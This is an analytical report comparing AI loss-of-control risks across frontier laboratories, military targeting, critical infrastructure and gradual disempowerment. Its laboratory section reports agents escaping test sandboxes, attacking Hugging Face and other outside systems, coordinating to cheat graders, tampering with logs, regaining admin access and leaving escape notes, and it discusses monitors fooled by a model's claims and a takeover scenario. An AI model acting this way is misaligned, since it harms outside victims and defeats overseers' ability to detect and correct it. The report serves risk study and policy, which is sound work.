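A dangerous model exists in the laboratory before anyone deploys it, so it could go wrong there first. That does not make the laboratory the most likely place for it to fail, since it might behave well there and fail only in a war. The argument for ranking laboratories as the highest-stakes setting is therefore much stronger if models already misbehave inside the companies that build them.

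### The break-ins of 2026

Between July and September 2026, several AI companies disclosed that their models had broken into real computer systems during tests. The OpenAI and Anthropic tests measured hacking ability, and the companies had switched off safeguards that normally block hacking.

The largest known case occurred at OpenAI. Its models were working on ExploitGym, a set of exercises in finding and using security flaws, in an environment meant to be cut off from the internet. OpenAI traces the trouble to May, when agents in training runs began leaving one another messages on an internal server that existed only to supply software packages. On 27 June a security tool raised an alarm. The staff on call linked the activity to an ExploitGym test but advised that there was no need to stop it. A week later the server failed under the agents' heavy use, and investigators found that somebody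 or something had taken administrator control of it. OpenAI made repairs and resumed the tests on 7 July.

The next day, agents reached the public internet. They worked out that Hugging Face might host the answers to their exercises and broke into its systems between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the following day as a customer worried about its own data. OpenAI did not find evidence that its own agents were involved until 20 July, after another internal alarm.

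Two METR staff members and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI studying what the agents had done. They published their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). In a summary, Greenblatt (2026) writes that about 1,200 agents used the message board between 7 and 13 July to help one another cheat, and that 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Within four hours the agents had a method of cheating that worked on every exercise. They then spent days trying to make the scoring system accept it, and some tried to tamper with logs.

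The four Anthropic cases introduced earlier were smaller. The models were wrongly told that there was no internet access, and they were not told which systems were off limits. Anthropic found three of the cases by searching about 141,000 test records. That search missed the fourth, a January break-in that was discovered in August while staff were collecting records for METR. A wider search of 481 million records found nothing else as serious.

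| Model | What it did | How it came to light | Known harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's unreleased research model and GPT-5.6 Sol | Escaped the test environment and attacked Hugging Face | Hugging Face's announcement, then an internal alarm | Ran code on 41 servers; copied four private code repositories |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published malicious code in a public library | Search of old records | 15 outside systems installed it; entered a security vendor's database |
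| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a company with the same name as its fictional target | Search of old records | Copied user data; deleted records |
| Anthropic's unreleased research model | Broke into unrelated outside accounts | Search of old records | Unauthorised access |
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task | Found in August, seven months later | Unauthorised access |

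What happened at OpenAI was much closer to active loss of control than what happened at Anthropic. OpenAI's agents coordinated without permission and tried to deceive the scoring system, while Anthropic's models each worked alone and did not try to hide what they were doing. Even so, OpenAI's agents were trying to pass a test, and nothing in the company's account suggests a larger aim.

Anthropic's unreleased research model spent a long time checking whether the internet it had reached was real. It wrongly concluded that it was in a replica of the entire internet, and stopped attacking as soon as it realised its mistake. But when Anthropic re-ran the episode from intermediate points, the model usually kept attacking.

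Other developers have had similar incidents. Meta has said its models hacked real systems during testing, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), and The Indian Express reported in September that Google's Gemini had hacked three companies. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a test in which the UK's AI Security Institute deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access and the model took a series of unauthorised actions. Because that access was deliberate, badly configured test environments can't be the whole explanation.

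All these incidents make ordinary use look somewhat more dangerous than it is, because the companies had told the models to hack something. Anthropic thinks such behaviour is unlikely when nobody has asked for a cyberattack. But national security agencies want these models partly for hacking, so the circumstances are less artificial than they sound.

Newer models behave better but are still not safe. In a replica of a misconfigured test, Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Anthropic also checked whether its monitoring would have caught the real incidents. Its new live monitors, which can block an action, reliably catch this behaviour. A separate monitor that reads a model's written reasoning afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 case. It accepted the model's mistaken claim to be in a simulation,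 much as an analyst might accept a chatbot's plausible but wrong summary.

The incidents suggest that laboratories lose control fairly often (a high p in the formula for expected loss) and are slow to notice (a high m). The harm, H, has been small so far. Nobody died, and the known losses are far smaller than those from a single mistaken airstrike.

### Why control might be hard to regain

People worry about laboratories mainly because a later failure might be impossible to undo. The simplest reason is that anyone who has a model's weights, the long list of numbers that make it up, can run a copy. A model with a trillion one-byte weights could be sent over a one-gigabit-per-second connection in a little over two hours. OpenAI's agents reached the internet on 8 July, and the company took its first steps to contain the attack on Hugging Face 12 days later.

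An escaped model would need expensive chips to run on, so it would have to steal or rent computing power, or find people willing to supply it. Laboratories can also limit how much data leaves their networks. But once a copy is running elsewhere, the laboratory can no longer correct it or switch it off.

A model that does AI research could also tamper with later models. Stix and colleagues imagine developers telling such a model simply to improve AI research. It does well, so they give it more resources and freedom. Ethics reviews and other rules slow it down, so it starts working around them. Each time this succeeds, its results improve and training rewards the behaviour. Eventually it might alter how the company trains its successors, sabotage safety research or weaken the monitors, and the developers would then have to look for the tampering with tools it had compromised.

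This scenario is speculative, but parts of it loosely resemble events in the OpenAI case. The unreleased research model had been in training while the first message board was available, and in July its agents built a new one after OpenAI had removed the shared password from new work. On 19 July, agents running a different internal model found keys and code that earlier agents had left on the server and used them to regain administrator control. Neither event looks like a plan to corrupt a successor. More worryingly, CNAS cites a Reuters report that an OpenAI agent left notes, apparently for future versions of itself, on how to escape the company's constraints. It is unclear whether this was related to the Hugging Face attack.

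OpenAI regained control. By 23 July it had reported shutting down all work involving the family of research models, though on 29 July it found another version and shut that down too. This is evidence that not every escape is permanent. However, the agents were trying to solve exercises, and a model trying to survive would presumably have been harder to remove.

Oversight might also fall behind even if no model resists it. Stix and colleagues illustrate this with algorithmic efficiency, or how little computing power a given level of performance requires, which they assume normally improves threefold a year. If AI assistance raised that to ninefold, a company would make a normal year's progress in six months. They call this tripling the rate of progress, but it is a doubling, because two ordinary years also multiply efficiency by nine. A true tripling would multiply efficiency by 27 each year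 and cut the time to four months.

If AI progress doubles in speed, as much happens during a three-month safety review as used to happen in six months. The company may already have replaced the model by the time the reviewers finish, and may have used that model to help build its successor.

### Evidence that AI is speeding up AI research

The best recent evidence on the pace of AI development at Anthropic comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It concludes that the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The assessment team spent eleven weeks examining the company, interviewing about 15 employees and reviewing internal data on test scores, computing power, staffing and the use of AI.

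The estimate is very uncertain. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives a main estimate of 1.9 times the earlier rate, based on an index of benchmark scores, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the scores give figures from 1.1, which would be hardly any acceleration, to 2.9. Adding other companies' models lowers the main estimate to 1.4. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) also points out that most of the evidence concerns tasks with clear answers. Progress on messier work may be slower.

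Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The company said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. That is a reasonable commercial concern, and perhaps a safety one, but it leaves governments relying on the judgement of a small team.

METR tentatively guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current speed-up. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, puts AI's share below half. Progress depends on researchers' ideas and on computing power to test them, and a company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to buy more of that computing power. In the model Tadepalli uses, doubling researchers' output alone would speed up progress by 46%, doubling experimental computing power alone would speed it up by 37%, and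 doubling both would double the pace.

The cause of the speed-up makes little immediate difference to people trying to supervise the models, but it matters more for how progress continues. If the speed-up comes mostly from AI labour, each better model directly speeds up the development of the next. If experiments matter just as much, progress can accelerate only as fast as the company obtains chips.

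Anthropic reported that its staff added eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–24. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, calculates from this that coding agents alone more than doubled each researcher's total output, assuming a line of code is worth as much as it used to be. Other METR staff disagree with the calculation, and the assumption is doubtful if AI writes longer programs than people do for the same job.

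None of this means that a model can improve itself without people. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says the company has not reached that point and that reaching it isn't inevitable. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that Anthropic's models as of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. On 10 November, Anthropic said in a securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress, citing its overall pace and what it expected from future models.

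### Two scenarios of lost control

*AI 2027*, a fictional scenario published in 2025 by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and three co-authors, begins in a laboratory. A fictional company, OpenBrain, uses a series of AI agents to speed up its own research. Stix and colleagues cite the scenario's estimates that algorithmic progress would be 50% faster by early 2026 and that AI would be almost as good as the best human research engineers by early 2027.

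In September 2027 OpenBrain has a model called Agent-4, which is better at AI research than any human and has goals of its own. Staff find signs that it has been interfering with safety research and intends to make its successor loyal to itself. A committee of company and government officials has to choose between pausing and staying ahead of China. In one ending the committee pauses, and people eventually replace Agent-4 with models they can understand. In the other the work continues, and Agent-4 builds a successor loyal to itself, which becomes a trusted adviser to the government and the armed forces. Fear of China persuades leaders to let the successor build a robot economy, and in 2030 it kills almost everyone with biological weapons.

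In the scenario AI 2027, people first lose control of AI at a company called OpenBrain, about three years before the deaths that follow worldwide. The armed forces help give the AI physical power, but by then their safeguards are of little use because the system advising them is already misaligned and much more capable than they are. The best chance to prevent the disaster is the oversight committee's vote on whether to keep using the AI.

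In Nidhi Kalra and Benjamin Boudreaux's military scenario, described earlier, an AI system misreads Chinese manoeuvres and launches jamming drones. People lose control of the system in the field, and the harm occurs there very soon afterwards. Nothing escapes from a laboratory, and the system doesn't need superhuman abilities or secret goals. A laboratory might have made the system less likely to misread the manoeuvres, but only the armed forces could have refused it permission to launch drones.

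Neither scenario is evidence of how likely its events are. *AI 2027* depends on a long chain of events, including rapid automation of research, a misaligned model and a decision to ignore the warning. Kalra and Boudreaux's story requires fewer new capabilities, so it is easier to imagine happening soon. It also leaves people alive to end the fighting, whereas the worse ending of *AI 2027* is permanent. Readers who rank settings by irreversible harm will find *AI 2027* more important, but those who rank them by what could happen next year may well choose Kalra and Boudreaux's story.

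### How a laboratory failure could reach the outside world

One objection is that a laboratory has no missiles, power stations or soldiers. A model that seized every computer in the building could ruin the company without causing a wider catastrophe. To cause one, it would need a way out of the laboratory, and whoever controls that way out would have a chance to stop it.

The break-ins of 2026 show that hacking is one route, and they also show some of the obstacles. Before publishing its malicious code, Claude Mythos 5 needed an email address, which required a phone number to register. It tried to buy a number with payment credentials and looked for cryptocurrency, without success. This ordinary anti-spam measure delayed the model until it found a free email service that the software library had not blocked.

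The incidents support the claim that a model can get out of a laboratory, but they are much weaker evidence that it could then do catastrophic damage. A model that can get into Hugging Face's data servers may still be unable to take control of weapons or reach a classified network with no outside connection. Breaking into a power company would not necessarily let it keep the electricity off for months.

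Later deployment is a slower route and requires no hacking. If a company misses a flaw during internal use, it may sell the flawed model to customers, including armed forces. The flaw could then reach many organisations at once with their permission. Unlike hacking, this route lets each customer test the model and limit what it can do. Shorter military testing would weaken that protection, so the danger from laboratories depends partly on how careful the military is.

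The reply to the objection is therefore fairly convincing for serious harm but less so for extinction. It is also a better argument about prevention than about where people will be hurt. A laboratory can correct a model once, before thousands of copies are in use, but only if its staff can find the flaw.

### Whether rogue AI is a distraction

In September 2026 Sam Biddle argued in The Intercept that talk of rogue AI in laboratories distracts from the danger of military AI. The record of actual harm supports him. The strike on the school in Minab killed at least 156 people, though AI's part in it is disputed. The false report about a Chinese ship nearly led to an armed boarding. By comparison, the laboratory incidents exposed passwords and data.

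A company may also be more comfortable discussing a future superintelligence than how customers use its current products. Warnings about a model's dangerous powers can even work as advertising. A targeting system can help kill the wrong people without any misalignment, but a reader who hears only about escaped agents might conclude that an AI system is safe if it does what its makers intended.

Biddle's argument is weaker as a reason to dismiss the danger in laboratories. The break-ins happened, and in OpenAI's case an outside organisation was the victim. Comparing deaths so far is a sensible way to rank current harms, but it can't settle a dispute about a failure that might happen only once, since nuclear accidents in warning centres have also caused no deaths.

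It is also unclear whether attention to one problem reduces attention to the other. Checking whether a building is still a barracks requires intelligence analysts, while monitoring agents in a data centre requires computer security staff. Biddle may be right that the two problems compete for newspaper space and legislators' time, which are more limited. But some of the failures have the same cause, which is that people did not act on information they had. OpenAI's on-call staff saw the activity on 27 June and let the test continue, and people at several stages before the Minab strike had information that could have prevented it.

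Ajeya Cotra, who helped investigate the OpenAI case, drew the opposite conclusion from the same summer. In a personal post for Planned Obsolescence, she wrote that the case was a major warning shot and might be the last. Her forecast would hold if future models learned to avoid detection before they caused another visible incident, but not if companies kept producing clumsy failures for years.

### Secret state programmes

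The argument that laboratories are the highest-stakes setting depends on private companies building the most capable models first. A government could change that by taking over a laboratory, stealing its model or building a better one in secret.

Stix and colleagues mention that companies might merge with government projects, and say that many of their concerns would remain. After a government takeover, the same staff would probably use the same model to build its successor, but for a different employer. Theft would not put a government ahead, since it can only steal a model that already exists. In *AI 2027*, Chinese spies steal one of OpenBrain's models, and China remains slightly behind. But theft does make control harder to regain, because the original developer cannot repair or shut down the stolen copy.

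A secret programme that overtook the companies would be a bigger change, but it would be very hard to hide. CNAS reports that leading American companies were expected to spend more than $700 billion on AI infrastructure in 2026. The Manhattan Project, the usual example of a secret technological race, cost about $2 billion in the 1940s, or a few tens of billions in today's money. A government trying to match the companies would need data centres, power supplies and a large share of the world's advanced chips. It would also need to recruit scarce researchers without their colleagues noticing.

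Secrecy would be easier if progress depended more on better software than on extra hardware. Stix and colleagues warn that a company might make very rapid progress without new construction that outsiders could see. A state that already had enough chips could do the same. Tadepalli emphasizes the computing power needed for experiments, which suggests that such progress would be difficult, though not impossible.

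Public evidence suggests that governments are behind the frontier laboratories. President Trump's June memorandum was meant to help national security staff catch up with the public, which the US government would hardly have needed if it had a secret lead. However, public documents are poor evidence about secret programmes, and even poorer evidence about China, where the line between companies and the state is less clear.

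If a state developed dangerous capability first, the frontier laboratory would be a military or intelligence facility. Its models would go through the same steps, from training to research on their successors, but classification would keep out most independent investigators. A properly isolated network might have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, but it would also have kept anyone outside the programme from seeing the warning signs of May and June.

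## Critical infrastructure and economy-wide deployment

Most AI systems are used outside the military and frontier laboratories, but civilian use could still lead to a serious loss of control. This might happen suddenly if a fault spread through power, communications and financial systems. It might also happen over many years if people lost their influence over institutions that no longer depended on them.

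### How failures spread

When a power line fails, its electricity shifts at once to the remaining lines. Suppose three lines can each carry 100 megawatts and are each carrying 60. If one fails, the other two carry 90 each, which is within their limits. If each had been carrying 80, the other two would have to carry 120 each, and they would fail as well. Grid operators therefore keep enough spare capacity to survive the loss of any one line or power station, and they have to notice each loss quickly to restore that margin.

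On 14 August 2003 a software bug silenced the alarms in the control room of FirstEnergy, an Ohio power company. For more than an hour its staff didn't realise that power lines were failing, several after sagging into trees. The last stage of the cascade took about seven minutes, and some 50 million people in the United States and Canada lost power.

Chin and colleagues describe control as a loop of sensing, deciding and intervening. Sensing failed in Ohio, while the Canadian telecoms company Rogers lost the ability to intervene in July 2022. A configuration error overwhelmed its core network and cut off more than 12 million customers, and its engineers struggled to reach the faulty equipment because they normally accessed it through the same network. The outage also spread to the financial system by stopping Interac, which handles debit payments across Canada.

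Financial failures can also spread through people's beliefs. In March 2023, customers who feared that Silicon Valley Bank would collapse withdrew $42 billion in one day, and the withdrawals ensured its collapse. Automated trading can spread losses within minutes, as in the flash crash. Transport failures spread more slowly but last longer, because stranded aircraft and crews are unavailable for the next day's flights.

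*Load-Bearing*, a Carnegie Endowment paper by Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026), points out that power, transport and telecoms increasingly rely on AI, while AI relies on electricity, water, telecoms and data centres. If a utility ran its software in a distant data centre, a blackout might cut it off from the software meant to help restore power. Backup generators at the data centre would help only if the telephone and internet links also survived.

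A common-mode failure, in which one defect makes many separate systems fail in the same way, can affect them all at once, whereas a cascade starts in one place and takes time to spread. If three neighbouring grid operators each had a 1% chance of losing their software on a given day, and the causes were unrelated, all three would lose it on the same day one day in a million. If one shared defect caused all the failures, that would happen one day in 100.

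Failures that occur close together can have separate causes. Outages hit Microsoft 365, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and several other organisations in November 2026, but the US government and the companies said there was no evidence linking the outages to one another or to a cyberattack, according to the Associated Press.

### The CrowdStrike outage of July 2024

The best-known common-mode failure of recent years came from a faulty update to security software, not from AI. The American company CrowdStrike makes Falcon, which runs deep inside Windows and monitors for attacks. At 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024, CrowdStrike sent its customers a small configuration file that required Falcon to check 21 pieces of information, but Falcon supplied only 20. When Falcon tried to read the missing one, it read memory it should not have accessed, and Windows crashed. Many machines crashed again every time they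 restarted.

CrowdStrike's automatic checker also had a bug, so it approved the file. The company then sent the file to all its customers at once instead of trying it on a few first. It withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but by then about 8.5 million computers had crashed, according to Microsoft's estimate.

That was less than 1% of all Windows machines, but many of them belonged to airlines, banks, hospitals and emergency call centres. Airlines around the world cancelled more than 5,000 flights that day. Delta cancelled about 7,000 over five days and estimated its losses at $500 million. Parametrix, an insurance firm, estimated that the outage cost the 500 largest American companies, excluding Microsoft, $5.4 billion. By that estimate, the outage did almost four times the minimum damage that Stix and colleagues set for bounded loss of control, though no AI system had misbehaved and engineers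 knew the cause within hours.

Withdrawing the file did not repair the computers that had already crashed. In most cases a technician had to start the machine in a recovery mode and delete the file by hand, and many machines also needed a separate encryption key. At 15 minutes each, repairing 8.5 million computers would take more than two million hours. CrowdStrike reported that about 99% of its customers' Windows machines were running again by 29 July, ten days after the crash.

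A staged release would have prevented most of this. If CrowdStrike had sent the file to 1% of those machines first, about 85,000 would have crashed, and the company could have stopped there. It has since introduced staged releases. Staging would also catch an AI update that crashed a utility's computers, because operators would notice the crash. It might well miss a model that kept running but gave slightly wrong forecasts, or one that failed only in a rare kind of storm. However, organisations use AI models for different tasks and with different data, so a flaw in a shared model may not affect them all in the same way or at the same time.

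### How far AI controls physical infrastructure

Pendleton and colleagues write that AI is becoming essential to managing the American energy grid, keeping transport safe and protecting communications networks. Grid operators mostly use machine learning to forecast demand and wind and solar output, and to spot equipment that is about to fail. Conventional software and human operators then decide what to do, such as whether to switch a power line on or off. At Diablo Canyon, a nuclear power station in California, staff use generative AI to search technical documents, not to run the reactor.

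Some AI systems control equipment directly. Since 2018, one has run the cooling in several Google data centres. Every five minutes it reads thousands of sensors, predicts how different settings would affect energy use, and sends instructions to the local control system. That system checks each instruction against fixed safety limits before carrying it out, and staff can switch back to ordinary controls at any time. A bad choice within those limits would waste electricity. Mistakes would do more harm in most other uses of AI in infrastructure, but the same design could work there because its safeguards don't depend on the AI being right.

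In December 2025, the US cybersecurity agency CISA, its Australian counterpart and agencies from several allied countries published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. Operational technology means the computers that control physical equipment such as pumps, turbines and railway signals. The agencies advise operators to use AI only where it has a clear advantage over simpler tools, to keep a person responsible for decisions and to make sure the plant can run safely if the AI fails. They advise against letting language models make safety decisions. They also recommend sending data from the plant to the AI system, rather than giving the system permanent access to the plant, so that a faulty or hijacked model could give bad advice but not operate a valve.

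The guidance is voluntary. The EU's AI Act goes further and classifies AI as high-risk if it is a safety component in road traffic or in the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. Its requirements for such systems, including human oversight, were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until as late as December 2027. Pendleton and colleagues found in December 2026 that few guardrails had emerged.

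Pendleton and colleagues compare the present with the 1990s, when utilities began connecting their systems to the internet. The connections were convenient, but utilities have struggled with cyberattacks ever since. Pendleton and colleagues want operators to add safeguards now because removing AI from a control room later could be very expensive. They also expect AI to replace staff, which would leave fewer people able to step in.

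### The argument of *Gradual Disempowerment*

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) describes a loss of control that could happen without an accident. It argues that large institutions serve people as well as they do partly because people deliberately influence them, for example through elections and consumer choice, and partly because the institutions need people. Companies need workers and customers, governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, and a set of beliefs can last only if it leaves the people who hold it alive and able to work.

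AI could then become a cheaper and better substitute for people in most of these roles. Competition can drive this change without anyone forcing it. A company that keeps human staff after its rivals have replaced theirs charges higher prices and loses business, and a government that decides slowly falls behind one that decides quickly.

As institutions come to need people less, they have less reason to look after them. In the economy, wages shrink as a share of income, so companies produce less of what ordinary people want. In culture, AI writes more of what people read and becomes the companion they talk to, so ideas that harm people can spread more easily. A government that gets its revenue from AI companies depends less on its citizens' goodwill, much like some oil-rich governments today. If AI also does the work of police and soldiers, the government no longer has to worry that human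 officers and troops might refuse an order.

Kulveit and colleagues think these changes would reinforce one another. People usually use politics to correct the economy, and protest or persuasion to correct politics. But wealth buys political influence, and both shape culture, so people who are losing influence over the economy, politics and culture at once may have no way to correct any of them. The process ends with people "unable to meaningfully command resources or influence outcomes", possibly permanently. It can happen without a sudden jump in AI capabilities or any AI system that seeks power.

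A little evidence suggests that something similar can happen to individuals. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) looked for signs of disempowerment in 1.5 million conversations with Claude, such as a user adopting a distorted view of reality or letting the model make a value judgement that was the user's to make. Severe cases occurred in fewer than one conversation in 1,000, though they were more common in conversations about relationships, and the rate rose over time. Users tended to rate the worrying conversations more highly than others. The study measured the potential for harm and did not track what happened to users afterwards. A user who asks a chatbot what to say to a partner is also very different from a society that can't change its government. But the ratings are relevant to Kulveit and colleagues' argument, since they suggest that customers may reward the behaviour that weakens them.

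### Critics and replies

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of informal notes, objects that people would still own things. If AI did all the work and earned no wages, the income would go to the companies' owners, who are human. If AI systems did earn wages, competition from new copies would keep the wages low, and governments could tax them. People with money would also still decide which films and news to pay for.

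According to the notes, most people might lose their influence this way, because ownership is very unequal, but not everyone would. The leaders of a few powerful states and AI companies could ask truthful AI advisers whether they were about to lose power and act on the answer. The notes therefore conclude that the convincing versions of the argument either depend on misaligned AI or end with power concentrated among a few people. The notes' guess is that well-aligned AI disempowering all humans is about ten times less likely than either of those outcomes.

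Supporters reply that even leaders who see the danger could lose to less cautious competitors. Suppose two companies have equally good AI. One tells its AI to make the company as powerful as possible. The other gives the same instruction but adds that people must stay in charge, so its AI has to wait hours for decisions that the first company's AI makes in seconds. The first company wins, with no person in charge of it. Leaders might also knowingly accept a bargain that keeps them rich for life and leaves AI in control afterwards.

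The story of the two companies leaves out the first company's shareholders, who have a selfish reason to keep the company. They could let AI make every business decision and still keep the right to the profits and the power to replace the system. That seems likely as long as the AI is honest with them. If it is only roughly aligned and tells owners what they like to hear, they may not find out in time that they need to replace it. The argument for total disempowerment is therefore much weaker than the argument that most people would lose influence. That loss would still be serious. Chin and colleagues always define control in terms of who has it, so by their definition most people would have lost control even if a few hundred owners had kept it.

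Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that Kulveit and colleagues describe many ways in which one loss of influence leads to another, but hardly any in which people notice and fight back. Jedlička finds this implausible, because societies have always argued about new technologies, organised against some of them and changed how they used others. Countries will also adopt AI at different speeds, so some could learn from the mistakes of others.

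This makes a smooth slide into powerlessness less likely, but it is only partly reassuring. Jedlička expects serious social conflict, perhaps caused by the mere expectation of very powerful AI, and lists lock-in among the forces involved. Opposition also works best while people have something to withhold. For example, workers can strike only if their employer needs them.

*Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) states this last point mathematically and uses it to challenge the hope that laws and courts will protect people. If AI does not care about people, they are safe only while what AI gains by cooperating with them, plus what it would lose in a conflict, exceeds the share of resources they need. Suppose people need 5% of all resources, and AI would gain 3% by cooperating and lose 4% in a conflict. The total is 7%, so AI does better by leaving people their share.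 If AI stops needing people, the total falls to 4%, and AI does better by taking that share. A legal system that relied on AI to enforce its rules would have the same problem, because the enforcer would have the same incentives. However, the result assumes that AI wants resources for itself, so the argument still depends on misalignment, as *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* says.

### Comparison with military use

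The table compares these civilian settings with military targeting.

| | Targeting systems | Critical infrastructure | The wider economy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deployments | Few systems, but more than 100,000 users of Maven alone | Thousands of operators, many with the same suppliers | Millions of workplaces |
| Oversight | Commanders and lawyers, mostly in secret | Strict for nuclear power, often thin for small water utilities | Many regulators, none responsible for the total |
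| Speed of failure | Seconds to hours | Seconds to days | Years |
| Reversibility | Deaths are permanent | Service usually returns within days | Easy at first, then progressively harder |

In the expected-loss formula, the number of deployments (N) is much larger for infrastructure and the wider economy than for targeting. Infrastructure failures are also easier to detect than military ones, because customers notice a blackout immediately, while a mistaken airstrike may never come to light.

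Infrastructure failures are less reversible than they look, because people can die before service is restored. In February 2021, a winter storm caused blackouts across Texas that affected more than four million homes and businesses. Most had power again within days, but the state attributed 246 deaths to the storm, many of them from cold. That is more than were killed at the school in Minab. Grid officials said the network had been less than five minutes from a total collapse, which could have taken weeks to repair. AI caused none of this, but the storm shows how much harm an AI system could do if it mismanaged a grid in bad weather.

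The wider economy differs from both because the harm there might never appear as a failure. Each office that hands a task to AI may be making a sensible choice, and the work may improve. Slow loss of control can also occur in armed forces. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* warns that human control over military AI could decline so subtly that nobody notices before people have ceded their authority. An army might go ten years without a mistaken strike while its officers lose the ability to plan a campaign by themselves.

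### The pace of change and the case for resilience

How soon any of this could happen depends on how fast organisations change. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI capabilities to keep improving quickly and call the technology transformative. But they argue that the speed at which people and organisations change will determine how quickly it affects society. For example, AI may speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials would still take years unless somebody also found a way to speed them up. In many fields this delay lasts decades, according to Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology*, discussed earlier.

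This argument is persuasive for power stations and railways, where equipment lasts for decades and engineers have to certify changes. It's less persuasive for office work, since an employee can start using a chatbot without waiting for the employer to reorganise anything. Slow adoption isn't necessarily safe either, as the armed forces show. Pendleton and colleagues say infrastructure operators are adopting AI faster than they can safeguard it.

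Kapoor and colleagues favour many kinds of defence against AI risks, of which alignment is only one. They say the most neglected is resilience, society's ability to withstand failures and recover from them. For a utility, resilience would include spare capacity, manual controls, software from more than one supplier and staff who have practised working without AI. These measures limit harm whatever the cause, which is useful when nobody knows which model will fail or why. During the CrowdStrike outage, an organisation that ran some of its computers on macOS or Linux could keep using them, because the faulty file affected only Windows.

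Competition makes it hard for companies to pay for resilience. Spare capacity earns nothing in a normal year, and a second supplier requires a second contract and more training. A company that cuts both will look more efficient than its rivals until something goes wrong.

Resilience is probably no longer neglected as a topic, but it may well still be neglected in practice. Kapoor and colleagues called it neglected while announcing a new research organisation that will work on it, so they have an interest in saying so. Woollaston (2026), in *AI resilience is the latest buzzword, but what does it actually mean?*, reports that British web searches for "AI resilience" rose by 4,500% in a year and that the OpenAI Foundation has committed $25 billion to "societal resilience". However, when the foundation first announced that sum in October 2025, it was also meant to pay for health research. The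 money also won't help a water company until somebody installs the manual valves and trains people to use them.

### Whether slow loss of control is easier to correct

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that people can wait to address gradual disempowerment. An AI takeover might leave no time to respond, but a gradual process would let people study the problem as it developed, with better AI to help them. If everyone were losing power, everyone would have a strong reason to stop it.

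That is a good argument if the harm is visible while it is still small, but skills can disappear without any visible harm. Suppose a utility has 100 operators who can run its network by hand, and needs 40 of them to restore power after a major failure. It installs an AI system, stops training people in manual operation and loses 10% of the remaining experts each year. In the ninth year their number falls from 43 to 39, and the utility can no longer recover from a major failure. Customers would have noticed nothing, and service might have been more reliable than in any previous decade.

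The slow mechanism can therefore make the sudden one worse. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes gradual loss of control as small disruptions that weaken a system until one critical event causes a catastrophe. At the invented utility, an outage that would be a nuisance in the second year might last for weeks in the tenth.

Dependence alone isn't permanent loss of control. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) reserves the term "permanent disempowerment" for cases in which people have lost their influence and have no realistic way to get it back. By that standard, the utility could still recover in its tenth year. It could hire experts from elsewhere or train new ones, though this would cost more than keeping its own would have. Recovery would be much harder if every other utility had made the same choice.

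The US Naval Academy went through a small version of this. It stopped teaching navigation by the stars in the late 1990s because ships had GPS, and brought it back in 2015, partly out of concern about cyberattacks. Bringing it back was easy because textbooks and instructors still existed, the Merchant Marine Academy had kept teaching the subject, and nobody had an interest in preventing the change. A government or company that had gained power from people's dependence on AI would be much less willing to give up that power.

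Slow loss of control is easier to correct in its early years, when it is also hardest to notice. Bengio and colleagues describe a similar "evidence dilemma" for AI policy in general, in which acting too early may entrench measures that don't work and waiting for proof may leave society exposed. Some measures largely avoid the dilemma because they are useful even if the fear proves wrong. For example, a utility, hospital or military headquarters could switch off its AI for a day each year, under safe conditions, and record how long its staff take to do the same work. If the time rises every year, staff are losing the ability to take over, and the organization would find out while it still had experts who could teach the others.

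## When defence and civilian users share one model

Armed forces still buy custom software from defence companies, but they increasingly use the same general-purpose models as banks, students and power companies. A frontier laboratory trains such a model once and then adapts it for different customers, so a flaw from training may reach a military headquarters and a hospital at about the same time.

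### From one model to several products

Training produces a model's weights, which the laboratory can copy as many times as it likes. It may fine-tune one copy by training it further on military documents, which changes the weights slightly. It may also give each version different standing instructions, add or remove filters, and let customers connect the model to different data and tools. The versions run on different networks, from the public internet to classified networks with no outside connection.

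Claude is an unusually well-documented case because Anthropic and the Pentagon went to court over it. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) describes two versions of the model. The commercial version has safeguards that detect harmful activity as it happens and sometimes block it. Claude Gov, the version for national security users, has a monitor that gives each prompt a risk score but can't intervene, and Anthropic can't see the scores. Claude Gov's usage policy also permits more, including offensive cyber operations. Anthropic can't enforce that policy technically, because it can't see what the Pentagon asks the model. Most of this comes from an Anthropic executive's testimony, which the government did not dispute.

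Whether a fault reaches every version depends mainly on where it enters.

| Where the fault enters | Example | Who is exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Original training | A backdoor planted in public web text | Users of every version |
| Fine-tuning for defence | A model that learns to deceive the enemy also deceives its own officers | Users of the defence version |
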